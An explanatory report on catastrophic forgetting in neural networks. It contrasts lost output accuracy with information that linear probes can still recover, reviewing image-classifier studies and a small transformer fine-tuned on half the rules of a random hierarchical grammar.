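# Forgetting in outputs and in representations: what a network keeps after fine-tuning

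## What it means for a network to forget

Catastrophic forgetting, which older papers call catastrophic interference, is the sharp drop in a neural network's performance on earlier material once training moves on to something else. A network computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them bit by bit to reduce the error on the current examples. Because all tasks share the same parameters, a change that suits the new examples can ruin the answers to the old ones, and ordinary training includes no check for this. Continual learning is the study of how to train one network on a sequence of tasks, but the problem also arises outside that field, as when developers fine-tune a large language model. They usually train the model on a broad mass of text first, and fine-tuning is further training on new and usually narrower data.

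When a fine-tuned network gives a wrong answer on old data, the information needed for the right answer may have vanished from its internal activity. Or the information may still be there, and only the last step, from internal activity to answer, has gone wrong. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference matters for safety training, because fine-tuning can stop an unwanted behaviour without removing the internal machinery that supports it.

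### Features and readout

It helps to cut a classifier in two. A stack of layers, the feature map φ, turns an input x into a vector of activations φ(x), which is the network's representation of that input. The last layer, the readout h (many papers call it the head), turns this vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The whole network is then

f(x) = h(φ(x)).

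The readout is normally linear, so it separates two classes with a straight line through the space of representations (or a flat surface, if the space has many dimensions).

If a representation had only two numbers, every image would be a point on a plane. After training on cats and dogs, the cats might form a cloud around (−1, 0) and the dogs a cloud around (1, 0). The readout classifies points left of the vertical line through zero as cats and points right of it as dogs. The network then trains on trucks and boats, which changes the feature map and moves both animal clouds two units to the right without changing their shape. The cats are now around (1, 0) and the dogs around (3, 0), so the old line classifies them all as dogs. Accuracy on an even mix of cats and dogs falls to 50%, the same as chance. But the clouds are as far apart as before, and a vertical line at 2 would separate them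 perfectly.

The same failure occurs if the clouds stay put and the line moves, which can happen when old and new classes share one readout. Accuracy also drops to about 50% if the two clouds overlap so much that no line separates them, but this case is much worse because no new readout of the same kind can restore the lost accuracy.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Shuffling the order of the numbers in the representation without changing the readout makes the readout multiply each number by a weight meant for another one. The usual tests then register total forgetting, although every number is still there. More generally, if later training in effect multiplies all representations by an invertible matrix M, replacing the readout's weight matrix W with WM⁻¹ restores the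 old answers exactly.

### Putting numbers on it

Number the tasks in the order of training, and let A(i, j) be the network's own test accuracy on task j after it has finished training on task i. For a later stage i,

output forgetting of task j = A(j, j) − A(i, j).

The corresponding measure for the representation needs a readout that fits the network's current state. Researchers freeze the feature map, attach a fresh linear layer, train only that layer on the training data of task j, and test it on held-out examples. This layer is a linear probe. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, describe it as an approximation to the best readout one could put on the network as it now stands. Write P(i, j) for its accuracy. Then

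representation forgetting of task j = P(j, j) − P(i, j).

Refitting the probe at each stage is essential because a probe fitted only at the end of task j would fail for the same reason as the old readout.

Papers use different names for the two quantities and different signs for a loss. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call them shallow and deep forgetting and subtract the earlier accuracy from the later one, so a loss is negative. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that earlier papers also applied "representation forgetting" to any shift in the representations, harmful or not. In this report, the term always means a drop in probe accuracy.

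Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into five kinds of bird, so random guessing would score 20%. After training, its outputs and a linear probe both score 90%. The network then trains on several unrelated tasks. Its output accuracy on the birds falls to 20%, while a refitted probe scores 80%. Output forgetting is therefore 70 points, and representation forgetting is 10 points.

The network may well have forgotten most of what it learned about birds, even though the probe still scores 80%. Hess and colleagues propose dividing the drop in score by the amount the score rose during training on the task. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that a probe on the birds already scored 78% before the network had seen any, because features learned for other pictures also suit birds. Training on birds then added 12 points, and later training took away 10 of them, or 83%. The output began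 at chance, gained 70 points and lost all 70, so its relative loss was 100%, not so far from the probe's 83%.

Hess and colleagues also train a second network on the same sequence of tasks but leave out the one in question. If that network, which never saw the birds, ends with a probe accuracy of 79%, then only one point of the first network's 80% is a trace of the bird training. This report calls such a trace residue, meaning information about earlier training that remains in the activations beyond what would be found in a suitable comparison network without that training history. Representation forgetting and residue are useful for different questions, and someone who only wants usable bird features can be satisfied with 80% regardless of its source.

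Accuracy differences have another weakness, whether accuracy is measured at the output or with a probe. New training can both improve and damage performance on an old task, and A(j, j) − A(i, j) records only the net result. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, criticize continual-learning metrics in general for this and observe that the field still has no unified definition of forgetting. They propose one based on whether a learner's predictions stay consistent across updates. The experiments on residue mostly use accuracies and losses, so the accuracy-based definitions are the useful ones here.

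### What the tools can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that the information is present in a form a linear layer can extract, but not that the network uses it. Even when the probe fails, the information may survive in a form that only a more complicated classifier can read.

Similarity measures do not use performance on the task. The most common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the activations that a network produces for the same inputs at two different times, and its score is unaffected by rotations and overall rescaling. The score shows how much a representation has changed, but Davari and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish changes that hurt the old task from changes that help it. They also note that CKA is sensitive to some invertible changes, which destroy no information.

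In a relearning test, researchers train the network on the lost material again and compare how fast it regains the ability with how fast a network that never had the ability learns it. The test can detect traces anywhere in the weights, including ones that a probe on the final representation would miss, but it gives little information about where they are. Without the comparison, researchers can conclude almost nothing, because a quick recovery may only mean that the material is easy to learn.

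The retrained reference is a network trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. It is the standard for complete removal, and Hess and colleagues use a similar network for comparison. It shows how well a network can do on the removed data with no memory of them, which is often better than chance. But it requires a full training run, and two runs that differ only in their random starting point will not give exactly the same results, so a small gap between a network and the reference is hard to interpret. A network can also match the reference on one measure but not on another.

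### From arithmetic to probes

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem in 1989 after training a network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, describes the experiment. The network first learned 17 sums involving the number one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9. It then trained on the sums involving two. Within five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by trial 15 the network got none of them right. By contrast, subjects in the human memory experiments used for comparison forgot old word pairs gradually as they learned new ones.

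Within the year, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) tested whether the ones were really gone. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, they rebuilt the network and reproduced the collapse. Of 16 ones problems, it answered an average of 8.6 correctly after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They then borrowed a method from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had measured human memory in the 1880s by how much effort people saved when learning something a second time. After 40 passes through the ones and 40 through the twos, they retrained the network on the ones together with the threes, which it had never seen. Three passes raised accuracy on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%.

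That jump alone isn't strong evidence of memory, because over the first five passes the network did about equally well on the unfamiliar threes. Over the first 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while a control network that learned both together from the beginning learned them equally easily. So the network had kept some trace of the ones, though less than the jump suggests.

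Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, had already analysed a related effect in a network that learned a set of associations and then lost them through training on others. When the network relearned only part of the old set, its performance on the rest improved too. Each association is spread over all the weights, so relearning some of them pulls the weights back towards values that also suited the others. French (1999) reported that relearning measures had become a normal part of the discussion, but warned that later work had found that not all catastrophic forgetting is so easily reversed.

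The same early papers contain the two remedies that recur throughout the later literature. One is what McCloskey and Cohen called concurrent training. Their network learned addition without difficulty when they drew the problems at random from the complete set. The modern counterpart is mixed training, which shuffles the data from all stages together, with no stage favoured. This removes the sequential training that causes forgetting, but it requires all the old data.

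In rehearsal, also called replay, the network trains on the new examples together with only some of the old ones, typically from a small stored set called the buffer. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried an early version, modelled on the way arithmetic textbooks keep returning to old problems. They phased in the twos, threes, fours and fives while gradually phasing out the ones. Thirty-five passes and 2,730 trials on other problems after its last practice on the ones, the network still answered 11.8 of 13 correctly. They took this as a sign that the collapse McCloskey and Cohen observed depended heavily on training in strict blocks, but they cautioned that small simulations like theirs, or McCloskey and Cohen's, could not settle the general question.

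Researchers began using linear probes to study forgetting much later. Lanzillotta and colleagues credit Murata and colleagues (2020) with an early demonstration that a probe recovers much of the accuracy a network's own readout has lost. Davari and colleagues reported in 2022 that the representations of image classifiers often lose little under plain fine-tuning, and *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (2022) found that representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are largely independent. Hess and colleagues directly challenged that optimism with their relative measure and comparison network.

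### Three meanings of "the knowledge is still there"

The addition network and the probe studies both support the claim that old knowledge persists, but they support different versions of it. The weakest version is that a probe trained on labelled examples of the old task can decode the knowledge from the activations. This doesn't show that the network uses the knowledge. A network may carry the distinction between two kinds of bird through to its last layer as a by-product of processing feathers and beaks, even if nothing downstream depends on it.

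A stronger claim is that the network still uses the knowledge, meaning that its predictions on some inputs depend on it. Testing this requires a case where the old knowledge helps with an answer the network still gives. Luo and colleagues created one with a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that had learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. It soon almost stopped producing French, but for a while a French passage in its input still helped it predict the English text that followed. This test uses the network's own predictions, without a probe or outside labels.

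The third version is that the network can regain the knowledge quickly, which Hetherington and Seidenberg tested. This overlaps with decoding, because fitting a linear probe is a kind of relearning confined to the last layer. But retraining the whole network can also use traces in earlier layers that are no longer readable in the final representation. The network can therefore relearn quickly even where a probe finds nothing, and fast relearning doesn't show that the network was using the knowledge in the meantime. In the bilingual transformer, the signs happened to agree for a time. Luo and colleagues found that French returned immediately under renewed training as long as its representations were intact, but much less readily once they had begun to decay.

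## Image classifiers trained on one task after another

Much of the evidence on forgetting in outputs and representations comes from image classifiers. Researchers can split one large collection of pictures into tasks of equal size, train a network on them one after another, and test what a new readout, or probe, can still recover about earlier tasks. The first such experiments, from 2020 to 2022, suggested that representations lose little information. A 2023 reanalysis found that most of what the probes recovered did not depend on training on the old task.

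### Two halves of one dataset

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split it into two tasks. In the main version, a network first learned to distinguish airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and then to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own readout on top of shared layers. Training on the second task did not change the first readout, so any drop in performance on the first task had to come from changes in the shared layers.

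The experiment used three standard architectures (DenseNet, ResNet and VGG), each trained long enough to fit its training images perfectly. The researchers then passed the first-task images through the final network and fitted a linear classifier to the activations.

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output, before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
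| Network's output, after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear classifier on the activations, after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear classifier on the activations of an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The outputs were still more accurate than guessing, which would score 20%. The linear classifier recovered 83% of the lost accuracy in DenseNet, 93% in ResNet and 96% in VGG.

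However, it received more information than an ordinary probe because it used activations from stages throughout the network, not just the final representation. After the second task, it put less weight on the last layers and more on earlier ones. The result shows only that the information was still somewhere in the network, not necessarily in the final representation.

The bottom row of the table shows untrained networks, which serve as a control. A network produces far more activations than an image has pixels, and spreading data over so many dimensions can by itself make classes easier to separate. The untrained networks scored much lower, so the number of activations alone doesn't explain the recovery. But untrained networks also lack any features learned from the second task. Learning about dogs and trucks may well produce features that help with cats and automobiles, and this control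 cannot distinguish those features from ones left over from the first task.

### Damage near the output

Ramasesh and colleagues used several tests to find where the network changed. They used CKA, a similarity score, to compare activations before and after training on the second task. Early layers stayed nearly the same, while late layers, those closest to the output, changed a great deal. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task hardly lowered accuracy on that task, so learning it required little change to them.

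They also reset some of the final network's layers to their values after the first task. Resetting the late layers raised first-task accuracy sharply, while resetting the same number of early layers raised it much less. When they instead kept the early layers as the second task had left them and retrained only the last couple of stages on the first task, the network recovered nearly all of its original accuracy.

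The late layers also changed most in an experiment with a single readout, so the pattern did not depend on having separate ones. The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. The broad categories stayed the same throughout, and only the kinds of picture inside each one changed. For example, a category of electrical devices might contain lamps at first and televisions later.

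Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment in 2022 with a separate probe on each block of layers. In their ResNet, output accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. The accuracy of a probe refitted on the last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, even though that block's CKA score of 0.22 would suggest an almost entirely new representation. Probes on the first two blocks each gained about a point.

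That the late layers change most is the early finding that has held up best. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* gives it a theoretical basis. It compares the representation of old data before and after later training, but first applies whatever linear map T brings the new version as close as possible to the old one:

discrepancy = min over T of max over x of ‖φ_old(x) − T φ_new(x)‖.

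The paper derives an upper bound on this discrepancy for a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The bound rises as the network learns more tasks and then levels off, sooner in later layers. Experiments on CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet collection fit the theory, and in them the final level was also higher in later layers. A small discrepancy guarantees that a linear probe can do about as well as before, but a large one doesn't necessarily mean the probe will do worse, because the representation may have moved in ways that don't affect the task.

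Ramasesh and colleagues also worked out a simplified case of output forgetting in which only the readout changes. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of features, f(x) = Σ θ_μ g_μ(x), where the index μ runs over the features. After the first task, freeze the features g and let the second task change only the weights θ. One step of training with learning rate η then changes the output for an old image x by

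Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′), where Θ(x, x′) = Σ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′).

The first sum runs over the new training images x′, and L is the error on them. Θ measures how much the features activated by two images overlap. It is zero when old and new images share no features, so training on the new images leaves the old answers unchanged. Otherwise, each correction for a new image also changes the answers for old ones.

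Overlap alone is not enough to cause forgetting, since training again on the same data would do no harm. The researchers therefore expected forgetting to be worst when two tasks are moderately similar. To test this, they blended the pictures and labels of an old task with those of a very different one in varying proportions, and forgetting was greatest at an intermediate blend. This may explain why earlier comparisons of similar and dissimilar tasks gave opposite results. A network trained only on ships and trucks forgot more after later training on animals than after training on other objects. But when the first task had included both animals and objects, later training on objects caused the most forgetting in the old object classes.

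### Longer sequences

Davari and colleagues went on from two tasks to sequences of ten tasks from CIFAR-100, 20 from a subset of ImageNet called MiniImageNet, and 200 from a version of ImageNet with tiny pictures. They also trained networks on ImageNet and then on three small, specialised collections of indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Apart from the two-task repeat, these experiments mainly compared plain fine-tuning with methods that try to prevent forgetting.

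One of these methods, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), records how the old network responds to the new images and penalises the updated network for departing from those responses. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The third method was rehearsal, with five or 20 stored examples per class. After all ten CIFAR-100 tasks, a ResNet-18 scored as follows on the first one:

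| Training method | Output just after task 1 | Output after task 10 | Probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Rehearsal, 5 examples per class | 82.7% | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Rehearsal, 20 examples per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Rehearsal with 20 examples beat plain fine-tuning by 40.5 points when measured at the output, but by only 11.2 points when measured with a probe. Similarly, when a network trained on ImageNet was then trained on indoor scenes, LwF kept ImageNet accuracy 11.7 points higher than fine-tuning did at the output, but only 1.6 points higher with a probe. Davari and colleagues concluded from results like these that in many standard cases representations "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

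Experiments on network width also suggested that output accuracy does not fully measure what a network retains. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that widening a network did little to reduce output forgetting. In the ten-task experiment, making the ResNet four times as wide raised its final output accuracy on the first task only from 20.8% to 21.2%, but raised probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%. The bound in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* also predicts slower change in wider networks. However, probe accuracy may have risen partly because a wider network gives the probe more features to use, not because the network retained more.

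### Contrastive training

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which falls as the readout gives the correct class a higher probability. Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) acts directly on the representation, moving images of the same class closer together and images of different classes farther apart. Researchers then fit a classifier to that representation. SimCLR, a related method, uses no labels and moves two altered copies of the same image closer together.

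In the experiments by Davari and colleagues, probe accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task was 70.4% after fine-tuning with SupCon and 64.8% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. SupCon did about as well as LwF, even though it included no measure against forgetting. On the 200-task sequence, its final accuracy was higher than that of rehearsal with five examples per class. SimCLR's accuracy started lower, dropped once and then stayed nearly flat.

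They also tried to restore the old outputs using five labelled examples of each old class. After training with SupCon on all ten tasks, they averaged the representations of each class's examples and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. This scored 48.0% on the first task, compared with 52.1% for rehearsal with the same number of examples, and it required no old data during training. For someone who wants the old ability back, this result is more impressive than that of a probe fitted to the full training set.

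Under SupCon, probe accuracy on the first task initially fell and then slowly rose, although the network saw no more first-task images. This rise doesn't fit the idea of memory very well. Davari and colleagues think later tasks improved the representation for earlier ones, which seems right. But if later tasks can raise probe accuracy on an old task, they can also keep it from falling while the network loses what it had learned from that task.

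### What the old task itself had added

Hess and colleagues developed this objection in 2023. As in the invented bird example, a probe may succeed by using edges, textures and shapes that the network learned from other pictures, before or after the old task.

The experiment split MiniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes each. A ResNet-18 was trained on 19 of them in order, and the last was kept to test how useful the network's representation was for a new task. The experiment was repeated with five random splits to even out differences in difficulty. The network only had to choose among the five classes of the task being tested, so random guessing would score 20% on average.

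On the sixth task, the usual comparison gave the usual result, with a large drop at the output and a much smaller one under a probe. But the probe had also gained much less from training on that task, because it was already well above chance beforehand. Hess and colleagues therefore applied their relative measure. In the earlier notation for probe accuracy, the relative forgetting of task j after n further tasks is

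[P(j, j) − P(j+n, j)] / [P(j, j) − P(j−1, j)].

The same formula can also be applied to output accuracy. By this measure, the output and the representation both lost nearly everything the sixth task had added. Later tasks followed the same pattern, with the representation losing at least as large a share as the output.

The first few tasks were an exception. For task 1, relative forgetting in the representation levelled off after one or two further tasks and stayed well below that of the output. This matters for the older results, because the main curves of Davari and colleagues follow the first task. Their appendix shows similar curves for tasks 2, 3 and 5, but in absolute accuracy. The two-task experiments could only measure forgetting of the first task. The general features a network learns when it starts from random parameters all count as learned from the first task, and later tasks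 keep teaching them again.

To separate the shared features from those specific to one task, Hess and colleagues used their comparison network, which was trained on all the other tasks but not that one. They called the difference between the two networks' probe accuracies the task exclusion difference.

Before the sixth task, for example, both networks have had the same training, so the difference between them is about zero. Straight afterwards, the network that trained on the task leads by 13.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. By the end of the sequence, the lead has shrunk by about 92%, to 1.0 point, with a standard error also of 1.0. Probe accuracy is still far above chance in both networks, and without the comparison network, researchers could easily mistake that high accuracy for memory of the task.

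Here the first task's lead falls from 23.4 points to 0.1, so it no longer looks better preserved than the others. Averaging the published figures for tasks 1 to 9 gives a lead of 15.4 points just after training and 1.0 at the end. All nine final differences are slightly positive, so a small real lead may remain, but Hess and colleagues considered the errors too large to draw a definite conclusion.

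The exclusion test also shows that the choice of method against forgetting affects the representation, contrary to what the first probe studies suggested. LwF's ordinary probe accuracy was only slightly higher than that of plain fine-tuning, but measured against the comparison network, LwF kept some information specific to the sixth task. A small rehearsal buffer did not clearly do so.

### How far the objection reaches

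Hess and colleagues also tested whether forgetting does harm when someone only wants a good general-purpose representation and doesn't care where its features come from. They saved a copy of the network after each task and fitted a probe to the combined representations of all the copies. This ensemble learned exactly what the fine-tuned network learned but could not lose any of it. On the task that neither had seen, probe accuracy was 36.5 points higher than an untrained network's for the ensemble and 24.9 points higher for the fine-tuned network. Excluding the gain from the first task, the ensemble improved almost three times as much as the fine-tuned network. The ensemble's much larger representation might have raised its probe accuracy, but shrinking it to the original size did not change the conclusion.

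The main results held up on CIFAR-100, although some effects were smaller over the shorter sequence. They also held up with a classifier that looks up the most similar training images instead of fitting a linear probe. SupCon, a contrastive method, performed worse than cross-entropy, forgot newly learned information quickly, and ended with almost no advantage over a network that had skipped the task. The training schedules differ from those of Davari and colleagues, so this doesn't refute their comparison, but the claim that contrastive training protects old knowledge looks doubtful.

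Starting from a good representation didn't help much either. When Hess and colleagues began with a network already trained on ImageNet, which includes nearly the same kinds of pictures as the later tasks, it quickly lost much of its generality. They attribute the loss to five-class tasks being unable to produce features of that quality again. So general features last when later training keeps renewing them, not simply because they are general.

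In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, fitting new readouts for every task at every stage. The new readouts recovered most of the lost accuracy. About half of that recovery was possible by only rotating, shifting and uniformly rescaling the representations to match their old positions, which suggests that much of their internal arrangement had survived.

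Anthes and colleagues were aware that features from other tasks could account for this. But probe accuracy jumped when the network trained on a task and afterwards stayed above its level from just before that training, which they took as a sign that information from the task itself had lasted.

But the network's probe accuracy on a task would probably have risen even if it had skipped that task and trained only on the others. Accuracy that stays above its level just before the task therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from training on the task. Hess and colleagues control for this with a comparison network that skips the task, and in their experiments it caught up almost completely. The two studies used different networks, pictures and lengths of training, so exactly how much the smaller network retained from the task is still unknown.

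The exclusion test also has limits. A tie in accuracy means that training on the old task no longer gives a probe on the last representation a measurable advantage. The old task may still have left a trace in earlier layers, or one that duplicates what other tasks teach, and a relearning test might detect either. The tasks also all use natural photographs, which have a lot in common. If the tasks were less closely related, the comparison network would have learned fewer features that help with the old task.

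Recent papers have largely adopted the more cautious view. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) describes the early claim that representations forget very little, and then the challenge to it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that representations accumulate knowledge over time but still forget. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), which mainly probes individual features, reports that a linear map restores most of the old performance, but that only LwF, of the methods tested, allows a full recovery.

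### A new readout for the old task

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, defend the optimistic reading that forgetting is mainly a failure to reach knowledge the network still holds. They trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters on ten CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes each, without rehearsal or any other protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. The accuracy of a probe on the last block fell from 61.6% to 46.8%, while probes on the first two blocks improved by about two points, which matches the earlier findings about late layers.

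They acknowledge that a successful probe does not prove that meaningful knowledge of the task remains. They credit this warning to a 2020 paper on replay by van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, and do not cite Hess and colleagues. To address the problem, they combine the probes with two further tests, which they present as independent evidence.

In one experiment, researchers saved a copy of the network after each task and tested the copies once all training was over. Every copy scored exactly as it had before. Saved copies don't change, so these scores provide no information about the network that continued training.

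In the other test, the classifier reset, Trivedi and Melwani froze every layer of the final network except the readout, which they replaced with a new linear one and trained on the first task's labelled data. Accuracy recovered to 41.5%, or 75.7% of the original 54.8%. They call this a stronger test than probing because it measures recovered performance directly.

The linear probe on the final representation and the new readout appear to be the same test. Both train a new linear layer on old labels while the rest of the network stays frozen, and both use the same images and features. The probe scored 46.8% and the new readout 41.5%, most likely because the new layers were trained differently. The paper instead suggests interference from combining features across all the layers, but the new readout uses only the final representation, just as the probe does.

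The reset therefore doesn't solve the problem, because any general picture features that let a probe separate the ten old classes would also let a new readout separate them. Right after training on the first task, the probe on the first block already scored 64.5%, compared with 54.8% for the whole network. Simple early features were evidently enough for much of this task, and these are the features that nine further tasks would be most likely to teach again.

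The starting point of zero probably exaggerates the recovery as well. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the final network was choosing among all 100 classes and always picked one from a later task. A readout trained only on the ten old classes could not make that mistake. The recovery percentage is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the original accuracy on the first task as 63.0%, which would make the recovery 66%.

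Trivedi and Melwani also compared the directions in which the representation varied most before and after the later tasks. The average angle between the old and new directions was 79 degrees, yet the probe kept 76% of its accuracy. They think the old information survived, spread thinly over many dimensions. But the same numbers could arise if most of the old features were gone and the probe was relying on different ones learned later.

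The measured overlap between the old and new representations is inconclusive. The 300 most important directions of the old representation captured 58.3% of the new activations, by squared size. The last representation of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so 300 random directions would capture about 59% on average. The top five directions captured 5.4%, compared with about 1% for five random ones, so there was some overlap beyond chance, but not much. Adding the old task's earlier parameter changes back to the final network did not restore performance on that task.

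The study lacks a comparison network trained only on the nine later tasks. Training a new readout for the first task on that network, with the same data and settings, would show how much of the 41.5% depends on having learned the task before. If the comparison network reached only 20%, the 41.5% would be good evidence that the original network kept something from the first task. If it also reached about 41%, the new readout would have learned the task from scratch, using features learned for other tasks.

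## A small transformer fine-tuned on fewer grammar rules

It is hard to tell what an image network has kept of an old task, because features learned from one set of pictures also help with another. An artificial language with randomly drawn rules avoids most of this difficulty. Nobody can work out one rule from the others, so a network that handles a rule correctly must have learned it from data that used the rule. Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on such a language, fine-tuned them on sequences that followed only half of its rules, and tracked the other half for up to ten million training steps.

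An earlier experiment with an artificial grammar had suggested that fine-tuning changes little inside a network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained a transformer to count different symbols in strings from a grammar, then fine-tuned it to count just one of them. Fine-tuning typically added only a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of the old ability. A linear probe could still retrieve the old answers, and the old ability returned after a few steps of retraining. But Jain, Kirk and colleagues used small learning rates, as is common in practice. Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate at its pretraining value and, in their main experiment, fine-tuned for up to ten times as long as they had pretrained, which was long enough for the old knowledge to fail.

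### A language built from random rules

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model to study how much data a deep network needs for tasks with a layered structure, such as recognising a face made of eyes and a mouth, which are made of edges. The model generates simple grammars at random. A sequence begins as a single symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with two symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those with two more, and so on down to the bottom level. The network receives only the symbols at the bottom, which are the tokens.

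A grammar with two levels of rules is small enough to write out. This invented one has three symbols at each level, and each symbol above the tokens has two possible expansions:

| Symbol | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|
| A | p q | r r |
| B | q p | p r |
| C | r q | q q |
| p | x y | z z |
| q | x z | y x |
| r | z y | y y |

Generating a sequence means picking A, B or C at random, then replacing each symbol in turn with one of its two expansions, also picked at random. For example, A could expand to p q, then p to x y and q to x z, which gives xyxz. If p expands to z z instead, the sequence is zzxz. Both sequences come from p q and differ only in how p is expanded. Cagnetta and colleagues call interchangeable expansions like xy and zz synonyms.

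No pair belongs to two symbols, so zz always stands for p, and anyone with the rules can work back from the tokens to the root. The network isn't given the rules, but it can discover synonyms because they occur in the same contexts. At the start of a sequence, for example, both xy and zz come before a q or an r and never before another p. A network that groups them only has to learn once what can follow a p. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks trained to classify such sequences do group synonyms. Once the networks had enough data to solve the task, exchanging synonyms hardly affected their inner layers.

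The main grammar in the fine-tuning experiment had four levels of rules, with 24 symbols at each level and six expansions per symbol. Each 16-token sequence involved 15 choices of expansion, so there were 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, grammatical sequences. The transformer had four blocks and 12.6 million parameters, and learned to predict each token from the ones before it. It trained for a million steps on batches of 128 new sequences. This covered only about one in 90,000 of the possible sequences, so the model could not succeed by memorising sequences and had to learn the rules.

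The transformer learned the lowest-level rules first. Higher-level patterns consist of relationships among the symbols below, so a network can hardly detect them until it recognises those symbols. Above the second level, each level took roughly six times as much training as the one below it, in line with the six expansions per symbol.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, describe how the best possible predictor would work upwards from the tokens so far to the symbols behind them, then downwards from those symbols to the next token. They found that the layers of trained transformers often resemble these two stages. On the way up, the predictor uses the rule that connects p and zz to interpret zz as a p, and on the way down it uses the same rule to produce zz when a p comes next. Fine-tuning could in principle affect one of these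 uses without the other.

The fixed tree makes this easy to measure, but real sentences vary in shape, and some have more than one possible structure. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) studies a version of the model with both complications. Luo and colleagues used the simpler version for their main experiments.

### Removing half the rules

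Before fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol at every level. The equivalent in the small grammar is to delete the right-hand column, which leaves only three of its 24 sequences (xyxz, xzxy and zyxz). In the full-size grammar, the deletion halved the options for each of the 15 choices, which cut the number of possible sequences by a factor of 32,768.

The new data did not contradict the old rules. A zz would still have stood for p, but no zz occurred. The training included no penalty on deleted rules and no rehearsal of old sequences. It did discourage the deleted rules indirectly, because a network's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so making the tokens in the new data more likely makes the others less likely.

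A network can fit the restricted data whether or not it still has the deleted rules, so the researchers measured what it produced separately from what it could still interpret.

### Measuring production and interpretation

To measure production, the researchers had the network generate whole sequences, sampling each token from its own probabilities. They then used the original grammar to reconstruct the tree behind each sequence, a method adapted from *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025), and measured the share of symbols at each level that had a deleted expansion. In the original language, this share is one half. Ungrammatical parts counted as neither kept nor deleted, so the researchers also checked whether the share was falling just because the network was producing more ungrammatical text.

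For the representation, they compared sequences that differed in one expansion, such as xyxz and zzxz. They took the final activations at the second-to-last token, where the network predicts the last one. They then standardised each activation, using its mean and spread over the unmodified sequences. If ĥ(x) is the result for a sequence x with only kept rules, and Rx is the same sequence with a deleted synonym put in, the similarity is

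q^R = (1/d) × the average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx),

where d is the number of activations, here 512. A value near 1 means that the swap makes almost no difference.

However, the similarity would also be high if the representation ignored that part of the sequence. As a control, the researchers replaced the symbol itself, for example by changing xy, which stands for p, to xz, which stands for q. If this lowers the similarity but substituting a synonym doesn't, the representation depends on which symbol is there and not on which tokens represent it. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) had used the same two replacements in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* to follow how networks first learn a grammar.

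In the full-size sequences, the researchers made these swaps at three levels of the tree, changing tokens 13 and 14, tokens 9 to 12, or the whole first half. The last token was always outside the changed part, so the correct prediction for it stayed the same when they swapped synonyms.

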